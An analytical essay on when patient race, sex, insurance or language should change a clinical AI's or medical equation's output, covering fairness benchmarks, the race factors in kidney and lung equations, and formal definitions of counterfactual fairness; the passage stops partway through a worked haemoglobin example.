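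Insurance status seems medically irrelevant, since a blocked artery is equally dangerous with or without insurance. Uninsured people may put off seeing a doctor and so arrive sicker on average, but lack of insurance should add little information once the nurse has recorded how long the symptoms have lasted and measured the pulse and blood pressure.

In the Emergency Severity Index, levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, staff expect the patient to need. If hospitals have done fewer tests on uninsured patients, a model trained on their records could correctly predict that the next uninsured patient will get fewer tests, and therefore assign a less urgent level. Insurance status would then help predict how many tests patients get, rather than how many they need, and the model would repeat the cost-based program's mistake of using the care patients receive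 to measure the care they need.

Insurance does matter to other questions. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' examples, a person with a low income asks how to get lung cancer screening without insurance. The person has been hoarse and short of breath for about a week and coughed up blood that day. A good answer would use the income and insurance details to suggest where to find affordable care. It should not use them to play down the blood, which needs prompt attention regardless of insurance. A single chatbot reply may therefore contain some advice that should change with income and some that shouldn't, and an auditor who only checks whether two replies differ will not distinguish between them.

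The need for an interpreter is a harder case because it affects how far the nurse can trust the findings. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a dangerous condition, and people with that condition answer "no" to the nurse's key question only a fifth as often as people without it. A "no" lowers the probability to about 2%. But if the patient didn't understand the question, his "no" provides no information, and the probability is still 10%. A nurse who acts when the probability is at least 5% should act in the second case but not the first, even though the notes are identical.

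Aljohani and colleagues say that attributes such as language should not change the triage level unless they alter clinical severity or the available history. When a language barrier limits the history, the sensible response is to find an interpreter and ask again, and perhaps to err on the side of urgency while waiting. The barrier would never justify a lower priority. In a vignette whose writer guarantees that the findings are correct, the need for an interpreter has no bearing on urgency.

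Other items on the list seem wrong as general rules. A nurse assessing a bruised infant would want to know about concerns over safety at home. A child hospitalized for a related complaint within the past 30 days may be having a complication. The exception in the prompt helps only when the vignette states the urgency outright, but in practice the nurse often has to infer it. Aljohani and colleagues also tested arrival by ambulance but left it off the list, presumably because ambulance crews tend to bring in sicker patients. When one of these details changes a model's answer, the change may be a reasonable inference, and counting it together with changes caused by race would be a mistake.

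### Ignoring differences that matter

A swap test can detect when a system uses an irrelevant attribute, but not when it ignores a relevant one. A program that didn't account for pregnancy would give the same answer for a woman and a man with abdominal pain, and its flip rate of zero would look like perfect fairness.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that research on language models has neglected this mistake. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. To measure what they call difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should, they wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the rest. Four benchmarks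 test facts, such as which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four test values that the researchers state openly, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

They calculate two scores. DiffAware is the rate at which the model picks the right group on the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction. CtxtAware is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and the times the model favours a group when it should treat both the same. A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly makes a distinction 150 times has a DiffAware of 0.6 and a CtxtAware of 600/750, or 0.8. A model that always treats groups the same has a DiffAware of zero.

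GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, two models from 2024, scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored higher on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was.

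Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the eight benchmarks covers medical reasons for treating groups differently. The result is still a warning for medicine, because clinical auditors use similar instructions. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews tested a prompt that included the instruction "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment." A model that followed it literally would ignore the patient's age, which Young and Matthews consider relevant to triage.

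A model may have the knowledge and still score low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They first asked each model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then asked for the answer. On the four value-based benchmarks, this two-step approach gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, even against a method that showed models worked examples from the same test set.

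Some of that gain may not come from better discernment. Half of the questions called for different treatment, but in the first step Llama-3-8B chose "different" for at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark. Choosing "different" that often makes a high DiffAware score more likely, whether or not the model can tell the cases apart. Zhang and colleagues recognize this problem and say the shortcut has moved to the first step. On two of the benchmarks, giving models the correct label for that step barely improved their final answers.

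Their account also concerns values more than facts. They left out the four factual benchmarks because a wrong answer on them might reflect missing knowledge. Medical relevance is closer to what those benchmarks test, since whether ancestry affects the danger of carbamazepine is a question of fact. A two-step prompt could lead a clinical model to consider whether sex matters to a case, but it couldn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

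A system can also exaggerate a real difference. Early evidence came from Zack and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, diagnosing, planning care and assessing patients. According to Young and Matthews' summary of the study, GPT-4 failed to reflect the actual demographic diversity of medical conditions and wrote stereotyped vignettes. The model is now several generations old, but the error can occur in any system that learns from text.

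Suppose the true frequencies are 10% and 2%, as in the earlier example, but a system behaves as if they were 20% and 0.5%. After a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10, it will estimate the probabilities as 71% and 5% instead of 53% and 17%. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, both patients should be treated, but the system will recommend treating only one. The attribute is relevant to the disease, and the system is right about in which group the disease is more common, but the change in its recommendation is still unjustified.

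### How benchmarks decide which questions to use

Most auditors avoid these complications by using only cases in which the attribute shouldn't matter, but the methods for picking those cases differ a great deal.

In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) started with 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams and asked GPT-4 whether changing the patient's gender or ethnicity would affect the clinical outcome. In *AMQA*, a dataset since renamed FairMedQA, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with the same number of questions from the same collection. They removed those that involved no patient, those that needed an image, and those in which an attribute such as sex or race might affect the diagnosis. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews used emergency records and left out only conditions for which swapping the patient's sex would be implausible.

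| Benchmark | Starting cases | Cases kept | Who judged relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiversityMedQA | 1,273 exam questions | 671 for gender and 665 for ethnicity, later 540 and 567 | GPT-4, then a team without medical professionals |
| FairMedQA | 1,273 exam questions | 801 | Fixed rules and GPT-4o, then four reviewers, two with medical training |
| EQUITRIAGE | 9,368 emergency cases | 9,346 | The researchers, who listed sex-linked conditions |

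The two exam-based benchmarks contradict each other. GPT-4 marked 608 questions as dependent on ethnicity. Xiao and colleagues removed only 472 questions for all three of their reasons combined, so at least 136 of those GPT-4 marked ended up in FairMedQA as questions where ethnicity shouldn't matter. Ethnicity is unlikely to affect the answer to nearly half of all licensing questions, so Rawat and colleagues' filter was probably too strict.

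When the judge is itself a language model, a filter that is too strict can hide bias. Rawat and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter the questions, then tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for bias. If GPT-4 wrongly treated ethnicity as relevant to a diagnosis, it would have removed the question, which then could not reveal the same mistake in the later models.

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) provides direct evidence that models are poor judges of relevance. Researchers gave models a gender to play and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. In neurology, LLaMA-3.1-8B found it relevant in none of the cases when playing a woman, 33.3% when playing a man and 50% with no gender assigned. GPT-4.1 was steadier, at 16.7% in all three conditions. Some answers were incoherent. In pulmonology, one set of responses rated the patient's gender necessary in 44.4%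 of cases but relevant in only 22.2%, although anything necessary must also be relevant.

FairMedQA's variants add a background story designed to provoke a biased answer, instead of changing only a word. The story must also be medically irrelevant, which is harder to ensure. A description of a poor patient's life might imply a hazardous job or a long delay in seeking care, either of which could matter to a diagnosis. Human reviewers checked the variants for changes in the clinical reasoning and edited fewer than 100 of the 4,806.

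*EQUITRIAGE* has the loosest filter. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 visits for obstetric complaints before sampling, and later left 22 cases unpaired because they involved conditions such as prostate or ovarian problems. These steps remove impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, but not patients whose sex changes the likely diagnosis. A young woman with abdominal pain and no mention of pregnancy would stay in, and a model might reasonably rate her as more urgent than a man with the same record. Some of the flips could therefore be justified demographic effects, though possible pregnancy couldn't justify giving women a lower priority.

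*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* describes a more careful procedure. Clinicians wrote the vignettes from standard texts and guidelines, and confirmed for each that the first diagnostic steps should be the same for both sexes given identical findings. This takes much more work per case, but anyone who disputes the result can look up the guideline.

### When experts disagree about the ideal answer

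Even experts may disagree about when a demographic fact is medically relevant. Pfohl and colleagues built EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 medical questions intended to draw out biased answers. Some of the questions come in pairs that differ in a detail such as race, sex or location. The researchers asked eleven physicians and nine health equity experts whether the ideal answers to the two questions in a pair differed, rather than assuming they should be the same. The reviewers also saw answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 and judged how those differed and whether they showed bias.

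The health-equity experts were more likely than the physicians to say that the ideal answers differed. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may concentrate on biological explanations, while equity experts also consider social and historical ones. For example, a physician might say that two patients with the same disease need the same advice, while an equity expert might want the answer for one of them to address a barrier that the other doesn't face.

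Members of the same profession also disagreed. Three raters from each group judged 102 of the pairs, and Pfohl and colleagues measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for the physicians and 0.26 for the equity experts on whether the ideal answers differed. If "unsure" counts as a third answer beside "yes" and "no", these values mean that two physicians agreed about 64% of the time and two equity experts about 50%. The equity experts agreed no better than chance when measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

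Experts disagreed partly because the question they were asked was so broad. Med-PaLM 2 wrote long answers, and the ideal answers for two patients could give the same diagnosis but differ in a sentence about costs. Some pairs also differed in more than one demographic detail. One compared a Middle Eastern patient asking about a heart transplant with a mixed-race, elderly, non-binary patient asking the same, and age alone could change the ideal answer. Experts would probably agree more often about whether a single stated change should alter a triage level.

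The ratings of bias fit the definition of relevance fairly well. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content, but there was no clear relationship when they thought the ideal answers should differ. A difference between answers is therefore a useful warning sign only after someone has judged the attribute irrelevant, and the low agreement shows how uncertain that judgement can be.

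Patient outcomes offer a way to check whether a demographic fact is medically relevant without relying on opinion. Young and Matthews's pain study describes a triage audit that did this and found harmful changes of priority linked to homelessness, age and substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. But some outcomes are themselves doctors' decisions, including hospital admission, which *EQUITRIAGE* used as one of its standards. If doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, admission records will make sex look relevant to how ill a patient is when it only affects how doctors respond.

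## The dispute over race in clinical equations

Doctors know why sex matters when diagnosing abdominal pain and why ancestry matters when prescribing carbamazepine. In other cases, race helps to predict an outcome but nobody is sure why. It probably stands in for causes that researchers haven't measured. Several widely used equations included race on this basis. Since 2020, medical organisations have removed race from equations used in kidney, lung, heart and childbirth care, and researchers still disagree about whether they should have.

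### A factor of 1.159

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. A rate that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. To avoid this, laboratories normally estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly.

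Creatinine also depends on things other than the kidneys, such as muscle mass. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, according to *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021). A formula that ignored this difference would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI therefore included race, along with age and sex, when it fitted a new formula to data from 8,254 people. The group worked with the logarithm of GFR, where adding a constant multiplies GFR itself, so the formula multiplied every Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

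For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives a GFR of 18.0 if he isn't Black and 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9 if he is. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney once his estimate is 20 or lower, so this man qualifies only if he isn't Black. A Black man has to wait until his estimate without the factor falls to 20/1.159, or 17.3. If that estimate falls by 2 units a year, he qualifies about 16 months later than a White man with the same blood tests.

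Whether this is unfair depends on which patients count as alike. If the factor is accurate for this man, his kidneys filter 20.9, and a White man whose kidneys filter 20.9 would have to wait too. But 1.159 is an average, so it is wrong for many individuals. A Black man whose kidneys actually filter 18 loses waiting time if the equation raises his estimate to 20.9 based on other people's creatinine.

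The usual explanation for the factor was that Black people have more muscle. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) cites later analyses that cast doubt on this. Inker and colleagues also cite a study of African Europeans that supported a lower factor than for African Americans. If the right factor depends on the country, it probably reflects how particular populations live or who belongs to them, and "Black" is a crude label for that.

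### Dividing the error differently

In July 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the problem. As *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts, it worked for ten months and recommended that every American laboratory switch to a new CKD-EPI formula without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula as

GFR = 142 × min(*S*/*κ*, 1)^*α* × max(*S*/*κ*, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age (× 1.012 for women),

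where *S* is creatinine, *κ* is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and *α* is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. For the man in the example, *S*/*κ* is 4.1, so the term with *α* equals 1. His estimate is 142 × 4.1^(−1.2) × 0.9938^50, or 19.1, whatever his race. Under this formula he can join the list either way.

Inker and colleagues compared this formula with the unchanged 2009 formula and with the 2009 formula without its race factor, which some hospitals had already removed. They tested all three in 4,050 people with measured GFR. The table shows the median errors.

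| Creatinine formula | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function, so a smaller race factor would have fitted these participants better. Yet removing race more than doubled the gap in error between the groups, and refitting didn't narrow it. Without race, a formula has to give the same estimate to people in both groups who have the same age, sex and creatinine, even if the groups' measured GFRs differ on average, so refitting can only move error from one group to the other. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, the errors in each group changed but the gap didn't.

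These gaps are small compared with the errors in individual estimates. With each formula, 10% to 15% of estimates were more than 30% away from the measured rate. For a patient whose true rate is 20, that is an error of over 6 units, about twice what the race factor added to the man's estimate. The comparison also provides little evidence about patients close to needing a transplant, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

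A better blood test would make much of this dispute unnecessary. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and its level at a given GFR hardly differs between Black people and others. It is still an indirect sign of filtration, and a formula using it alone is no more precise than one using creatinine. But formulas that combine the two put over 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured rate in both groups, and without race they left a smaller gap between the groups than the creatinine formulas did. A later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that combined formulas overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 in both Black and non-Black participants, though the figure for Black participants was very uncertain. However, the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available, according to *Comparison of three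 creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

### What a lower estimate does to a patient

A lower estimate of kidney function helps a Black patient who needs a transplant or a specialist, but it can also keep that patient from getting treatments that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, give the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug. When doctors moved from raw creatinine to estimates that included race, more Black patients became eligible for metformin and the racial gap in prescriptions narrowed. Other researchers have warned that removing race could lead doctors to give Black patients lower doses of chemotherapy and hospitals to turn away more Black people who offer to donate a kidney.

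The change in the formula seems so far to have had less effect than either side expected, at least in one health system. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) summarises a study of 574,194 adults at Stanford's hospitals and clinics, which switched formulas on 1 December 2021. Black patients' estimated kidney function fell, which put them in more severe stages of disease, but referrals and visits to kidney specialists didn't change meaningfully. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and a wealthy university hospital may not be typical. Still, referrals depend on doctors' judgement, which may not change when the estimate does.

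Transplant lists use a fixed threshold, so the formula directly affected when patients qualified. The network that runs the American list stopped allowing race-based estimates in 2022 and began restoring lost waiting time to Black candidates in 2023.

### Lungs, births and hearts

Researchers can check the kidney formula's predictions against measured GFR. Equations for lung function instead define what is normal. A spirometer measures how much air a patient can breathe out, and the doctor compares the result with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In the United States, spirometers lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients and 4% to 6% for Asian patients.

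Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres and a patient breathes out 3.0 litres, which is 75% of the expected volume. If a 13% correction lowers the expected volume to 3.48 litres, the same breath is 86% of it. A doctor who investigates any result below 80% would investigate this patient only if the correction were not applied.

The corrected figure may be an accurate average for Black people without known lung disease. But if polluted air and poor childhood nutrition have lowered that average, the correction treats damage as normal. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who used lower lung readings to argue that Black people were fit for slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and White men without properly accounting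 for their living conditions, and manufacturers built versions of that figure into their machines.

In 2023, European and American respiratory societies endorsed equations that average across racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues collect projections of the effects, which again include both benefits and harms. Black adults' eligibility for compensation for lung damage would roughly double, and Black and Asian transplant candidates would wait about four days less. More Black applicants would also fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. In a study of American surgeons given hypothetical cases, the switch cut the share of Black patients referred for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. These results come from models and hypothetical cases, so they show what could happen if doctors applied the new numbers mechanically.

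The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean has another problem. The outcome it predicts is partly a decision by staff, because labour counts as failed when a doctor decides to operate. The 2007 version subtracted 0.671 from the log-odds of success for a Black woman and 0.680 for a Hispanic woman. If a White woman's chance was 60%, her odds were 1.5. For a Black woman with the same history, the odds were 1.5 × *e*^(−0.671) = 0.77, which is a chance of 43%. A doctor who saw 43% might advise against trying, and later records would then contain fewer Black women who had tried or succeeded.

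Vyas and colleagues note that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the study behind the calculator, but the developers left them out. Predictive power evidently wasn't their only criterion for including a variable. The 2021 version replaced race and ethnicity with treatment for high blood pressure. Horsfall and colleagues judge that race-neutral equations in obstetrics have shown promise for fairness without losing accuracy.

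For heart disease, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations leave out race but also add other measures of health, so comparing them with the older equations can't isolate the effect of race. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) isolated it by using the older heart equation to calculate each person's risk as if they belonged to each racial group in turn. They then averaged the results, weighting each group by how common it was among people with the same risk factors. The resulting version ignored race but was otherwise unchanged. It underestimated Black people's risk, but 98% of people got the same recommendation from both versions about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The figures were 97% for drugs to prevent breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer scans.

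### The case for taking race out

Vyas and colleagues think researchers should record race to find out who gets worse care, but they object to building it into the tools used to decide that care. Developers typically notice that race correlates with an outcome and add it to the equation without asking what it represents. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, for instance, included race in its calculators for heart surgery, though it acknowledged that it didn't know why race mattered.

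Vyas and colleagues accept that a correction might be right if the difference between racial groups had a genetic cause. They consider this very unlikely in most cases, because there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. They think the differences often come from racism and its physical effects, such as chronic stress. A correction then presents an injustice as a fact about Black bodies, and it can direct care away from the people who suffered it. One heart failure score adds three points for any patient who isn't Black. More points mean a higher predicted risk of death and a stronger claim on resources, so Black patients are at a disadvantage.

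The categories are also hard to apply to some patients. Vyas and colleagues raise two questions that no guideline answered: how the kidney formula should handle a patient with a White mother and a Black father, and whether a Black woman from the Dominican Republic should get both deductions in the birth calculator.

"Hidden in Plain Sight" proposes that doctors ask whether robust evidence supports a race correction, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the racial difference, and whether using the correction would relieve or worsen inequities. While the cause of a difference remains uncertain, the paper favours whichever practice may reduce inequity.

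The last test is hard to apply to an equation that serves many decisions, since the kidney factor delayed transplants but made metformin available. There is a good case for demanding a mechanism, even though Manski has argued that prediction doesn't require causes. His argument holds as long as the future resembles the data, but someone who doesn't know what race stands for can't tell when it will stop working, whether because the patient lives in France or because the population has changed since 1974.

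### The case for keeping it

Manski and colleagues model a doctor who wants only the best expected health for her patient. In their model, patients of every race do at least as well when she uses race along with everything else she can observe.

A small example shows why. Suppose a treatment's side effects and expense together amount to a loss of 1 unit, and the treatment gives 10 units of benefit to someone who has the disease. Treating is then worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 10%. Two groups of equal size have the same findings, but the risk is 16% in one and 8% in the other. A doctor who can't use race sees an average risk of 12% and treats everyone. People in the first group gain 0.16 × 10 − 1 = 0.6 on average, and people in the second lose 0.2. A doctor who can use race treats only the first group, which still gains 0.6, while the second loses nothing. Whatever the numbers,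 neither group does worse on average when the doctor can use race, because the doctor can still treat everyone alike when that is best.

Manski and colleagues use a two-period model to answer the objection that racism caused the difference in risk. In the first period, society can prevent disease by improving the conditions that make some groups sicker. In the second, the patient is already ill or at risk, and withholding information from the doctor doesn't undo the earlier harm. They challenge opponents to explain why doctors may use every other observable characteristic but not race. Andrew Briggs, an economist they quote, answers that race is different because it is a proxy for so many things, most of them probably social.

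The argument holds only if the risk estimates are accurate and describe risks of disease, unlike the birth calculator's predictions of what staff will do. It also assumes a doctor who thinks only of the patient, whereas some critics worry about everyone else. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, a critic named Jones objects that doctors who use race encourage the public to think that race is real.

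Coots and colleagues estimate the size of the benefit. They set the value of correctly treating one person who has the disease at 1. Using race in the heart equation then adds 2.0 per 10,000 people, on top of the 388 that the race-blind version provides. For breast cancer it adds 0.49 on top of 11, and for lung cancer 1.76 on top of 158. As in their diabetes study, the gain is small because the people whose treatment changes are near the threshold. These figures assume that the equations with race are accurate, which is part of what the critics dispute. Even someone who accepts the figures could want race removed if they think that racial categories do even slight harm to society.

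The effect of using race changes when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients to a baseline of 533, because the race-blind equation ranks many of them too low. In the kidney case, the race factor set Black patients back in the competition for a scarce organ. *Predictably unequal* instead distinguishes predictions that help a patient choose from predictions that move people up or down a scale with one clearly better end, and considers race much less objectionable in the first kind. On that view, a patient deciding about a statin may want the most accurate estimate available, but a patient competing for a kidney has reason to object to a correction that puts him further back.

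### Correcting for poorer records

Race can also improve a prediction when the other information is less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using colorectal cancer, for which family history is a standard risk factor. Some patients don't know their relatives' diagnoses, and some doctors don't ask. A record of "no family history" is then weaker evidence of low risk.

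The data covered 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than White participants to say they didn't know their family history (7.2% versus 4.4%) and less likely to report a relative with the cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%), although they developed it slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of developing the cancer within ten years by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

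Zink and colleagues then compared an algorithm without race to one that included race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups. Adding race barely improved how well the algorithm ranked Black participants by risk. Its score rose from 0.608 to 0.611, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including race had a much larger effect on who counted as high-risk, raising the Black share of the half of participants rated riskier from 66.1% to 74.4%. Removing race here could mean less screening for Black patients, the reverse of what happened with the kidney formula.

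Poor records probably explain only part of this. In the algorithm with race, Black participants without a reported family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants without one. If Black participants had affected relatives as often as White participants did, about 2.7% of those with no recorded history would have an unreported one. If each unreported history raised risk by the 80% the algorithm found for White participants, the group's average risk would rise by only about 2%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including access to care and the environment. The race term therefore corrects for some bad data, but it mostly stands in for unmeasured disadvantage, which is what critics dislike. In this case, that gets disadvantaged people more care.

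### Do patients end up better off?

A recent study of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections, suggests that a fairer prediction doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Doctors use UTICalc to decide whether to collect urine from a feverish child under two with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version estimated a lower risk for Black children. The 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infections.

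Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared how often the old and new versions caught real infections, and found that the new version's rate was significantly more equal across racial groups. They then built a decision tree covering the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and possible resistance to them, and gave each outcome a value. With the new version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while 8 of 180 other children gained one and 35 lost one. The average value of the outcomes stayed almost the same, at 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new.

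Anderson and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that removing race made the predictions fairer but not the outcomes. The gap in outcomes between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and a result that isn't statistically significant in fewer than 300 children doesn't show that nothing changed. Their values come from what insurers or patients would pay, which may miss much of what matters to a child in pain. The new version also added two predictors, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of removing race.

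Wider reviews have found mixed evidence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality examined 12 studies of how algorithms affect racial disparities. According to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, four found that algorithms could improve equity, one found no effect, and seven found that they could perpetuate inequities, in some cases by including race and in others by leaving it out.

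### When each side would accept the effect

Both sides of the dispute would reject a race term that doesn't improve prediction in new patients. The STONE score for kidney stones, for example, gave extra points to patients who weren't Black, but when other researchers tested the score, race didn't predict stones.

Both sides would also drop race once a better measure is available, because race would then add nothing to the prediction. For example, many Black patients have a harmless genetic trait that lowers their white blood cell count, and doctors who ignored this sent them for needless specialist visits and tests. With a test for the trait, doctors don't need to guess from race.

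The main disagreement is about cases where race improves the prediction and doctors have no better measure. Manski and colleagues would use race in these cases, because each patient can expect to do at least as well as they would without it. Vyas and colleagues would also require a plausible mechanism and a benefit to the disadvantaged group. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests including race only when it makes a model fairer and its role is clear, which is close to the stricter standard.

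| Equation | Does race improve prediction? | Effect of using race on minority patients | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function from creatinine | Yes | Delays transplants, allows more drug treatment | Cystatin C with creatinine |
| Lung function | For lung volume, yes; for disease, unclear | Hides some disease, allows more surgery | Past exposures, which doctors rarely know |
| Colorectal cancer | Slightly | More screening for Black patients | Complete family histories |
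| Kidney stones (STONE) | Not in a later test | May discourage investigation | None needed |

Only the colorectal equation comes close to satisfying everyone, and only until the records improve. For kidney function, both sides should prefer the formula that combines creatinine with cystatin C. Using creatinine alone, without race, leaves a larger gap in accuracy than keeping the old race factor or adding cystatin C. Someone could still defend that choice by arguing that overestimating a Black patient's kidney function does more harm than underestimating it, but that is a judgement about harms that accuracy can't settle.

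### Withdrawn formulas in language models

A laboratory can replace a formula overnight, as Stanford's did, but the developers of a language model can't remove the old formula by deleting a single line, and it appears in years of textbooks, guidelines and articles. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, including how to calculate kidney function and lung capacity for a Black patient. Every chatbot gave some race-based answers, and some justified the kidney factor with the claim about muscle. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test current models but doesn't show how they would answer.

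The kidney formula is especially suited to such a test because each version gives a different result. An auditor could describe the 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, once as Black and once as White, and ask for his GFR. A model that uses the 2021 formula should answer 19.1 both times. Answers of 20.9 when he is described as Black and 18.0 when he is described as White would show that the model had applied the old race factor. Answers of 18.0 both times would mean that it had used the 2009 formula with the factor deleted. *CYSTATIN C* says that Europe's laboratory federation still supports that version. The auditor should also ask whether the man needs a specialist or can join a transplant list, since a model might give the new formula when asked for it but still base its advice on the old one.

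If the two men get different advice, a defender of race terms could reply that the same creatinine level indicates different kidney function, on average, in Black and White patients. The auditor can rule out that defence by adding the same directly measured GFR to both descriptions. Race then adds no information about how well the kidneys filter, so neither side of the dispute would have a reason to accept different estimates.

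## Formal definitions of an unjustified demographic effect

Computer scientists have defined three standards for when a system's answer depends unfairly on an attribute such as race or sex. The standards differ in what else changes along with the attribute. An auditor might compare two patient descriptions that have the same measured GFR and differ only in race. For some medical questions, changing only the attribute is the wrong comparison, because the same blood count can mean different things in a woman and a man. The three standards can disagree even about a routine anaemia test.

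### Changing the label

Let *a* be the patient's attribute, *x* everything else in the description, and *f*(*x*, *a*) the system's answer. The system is invariant to the label if

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′)

for every description *x* and every pair of values *a* and *a*′. In words, editing the attribute and nothing else never changes the answer. (For a language model, whose answers can vary between runs, each side stands for the whole spread of answers.) A swap test checks this equation for one description at a time, and the flip rate is how often it fails.

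If the equation holds everywhere, the system behaves exactly like one that never received the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and argues that it isn't enough.

Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Suppose a laboratory program reports anaemia when haemoglobin is below 12 grams per decilitre in women or below 13 in men. It reports that a woman with a level of 12.5 isn't anaemic, but if someone changes "woman" to "man" on the form, it reports that she is. This violates the equation, and an auditor who counts flips would count this one against the program.

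Few doctors would agree with the auditor. Men usually have more haemoglobin than women, so 12.5 is normal for a woman but low for a man. The program could satisfy the equation by using one limit for everyone, but a limit of 12 would miss anaemic men and a limit of 13 would label healthy women anaemic.

### Changing the person

Kusner and colleagues compare the patient with the person she would have been in another group. They call a system counterfactually fair if

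*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every answer *y* and every other value *a*′. Here *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the answer the system would have given had the person's attribute been *a*′. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides are about the same actual person, with findings *x* and attribute *a*. If *x*(*a*′) stands for what her findings would have been, the requirement in simple cases is *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*(*a*′), *a*′). The label swap leaves *x* as it was.

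Working out *x*(*a*′) takes a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on other facts and on background factors that the attribute doesn't affect. Suppose haemoglobin equals an average for the person's sex, 13.5 for women and 15.0 for men, plus a personal background term *U*. The calculation for the woman then has three steps:

1. Infer her background term from what is known about her: *U* = 12.5 − 13.5 = −1.0.
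2. Set her sex to male in the model, and leave *U* alone.
3. Recalculate her haemoglobin: 15.0 − 1.0 = 14.0.

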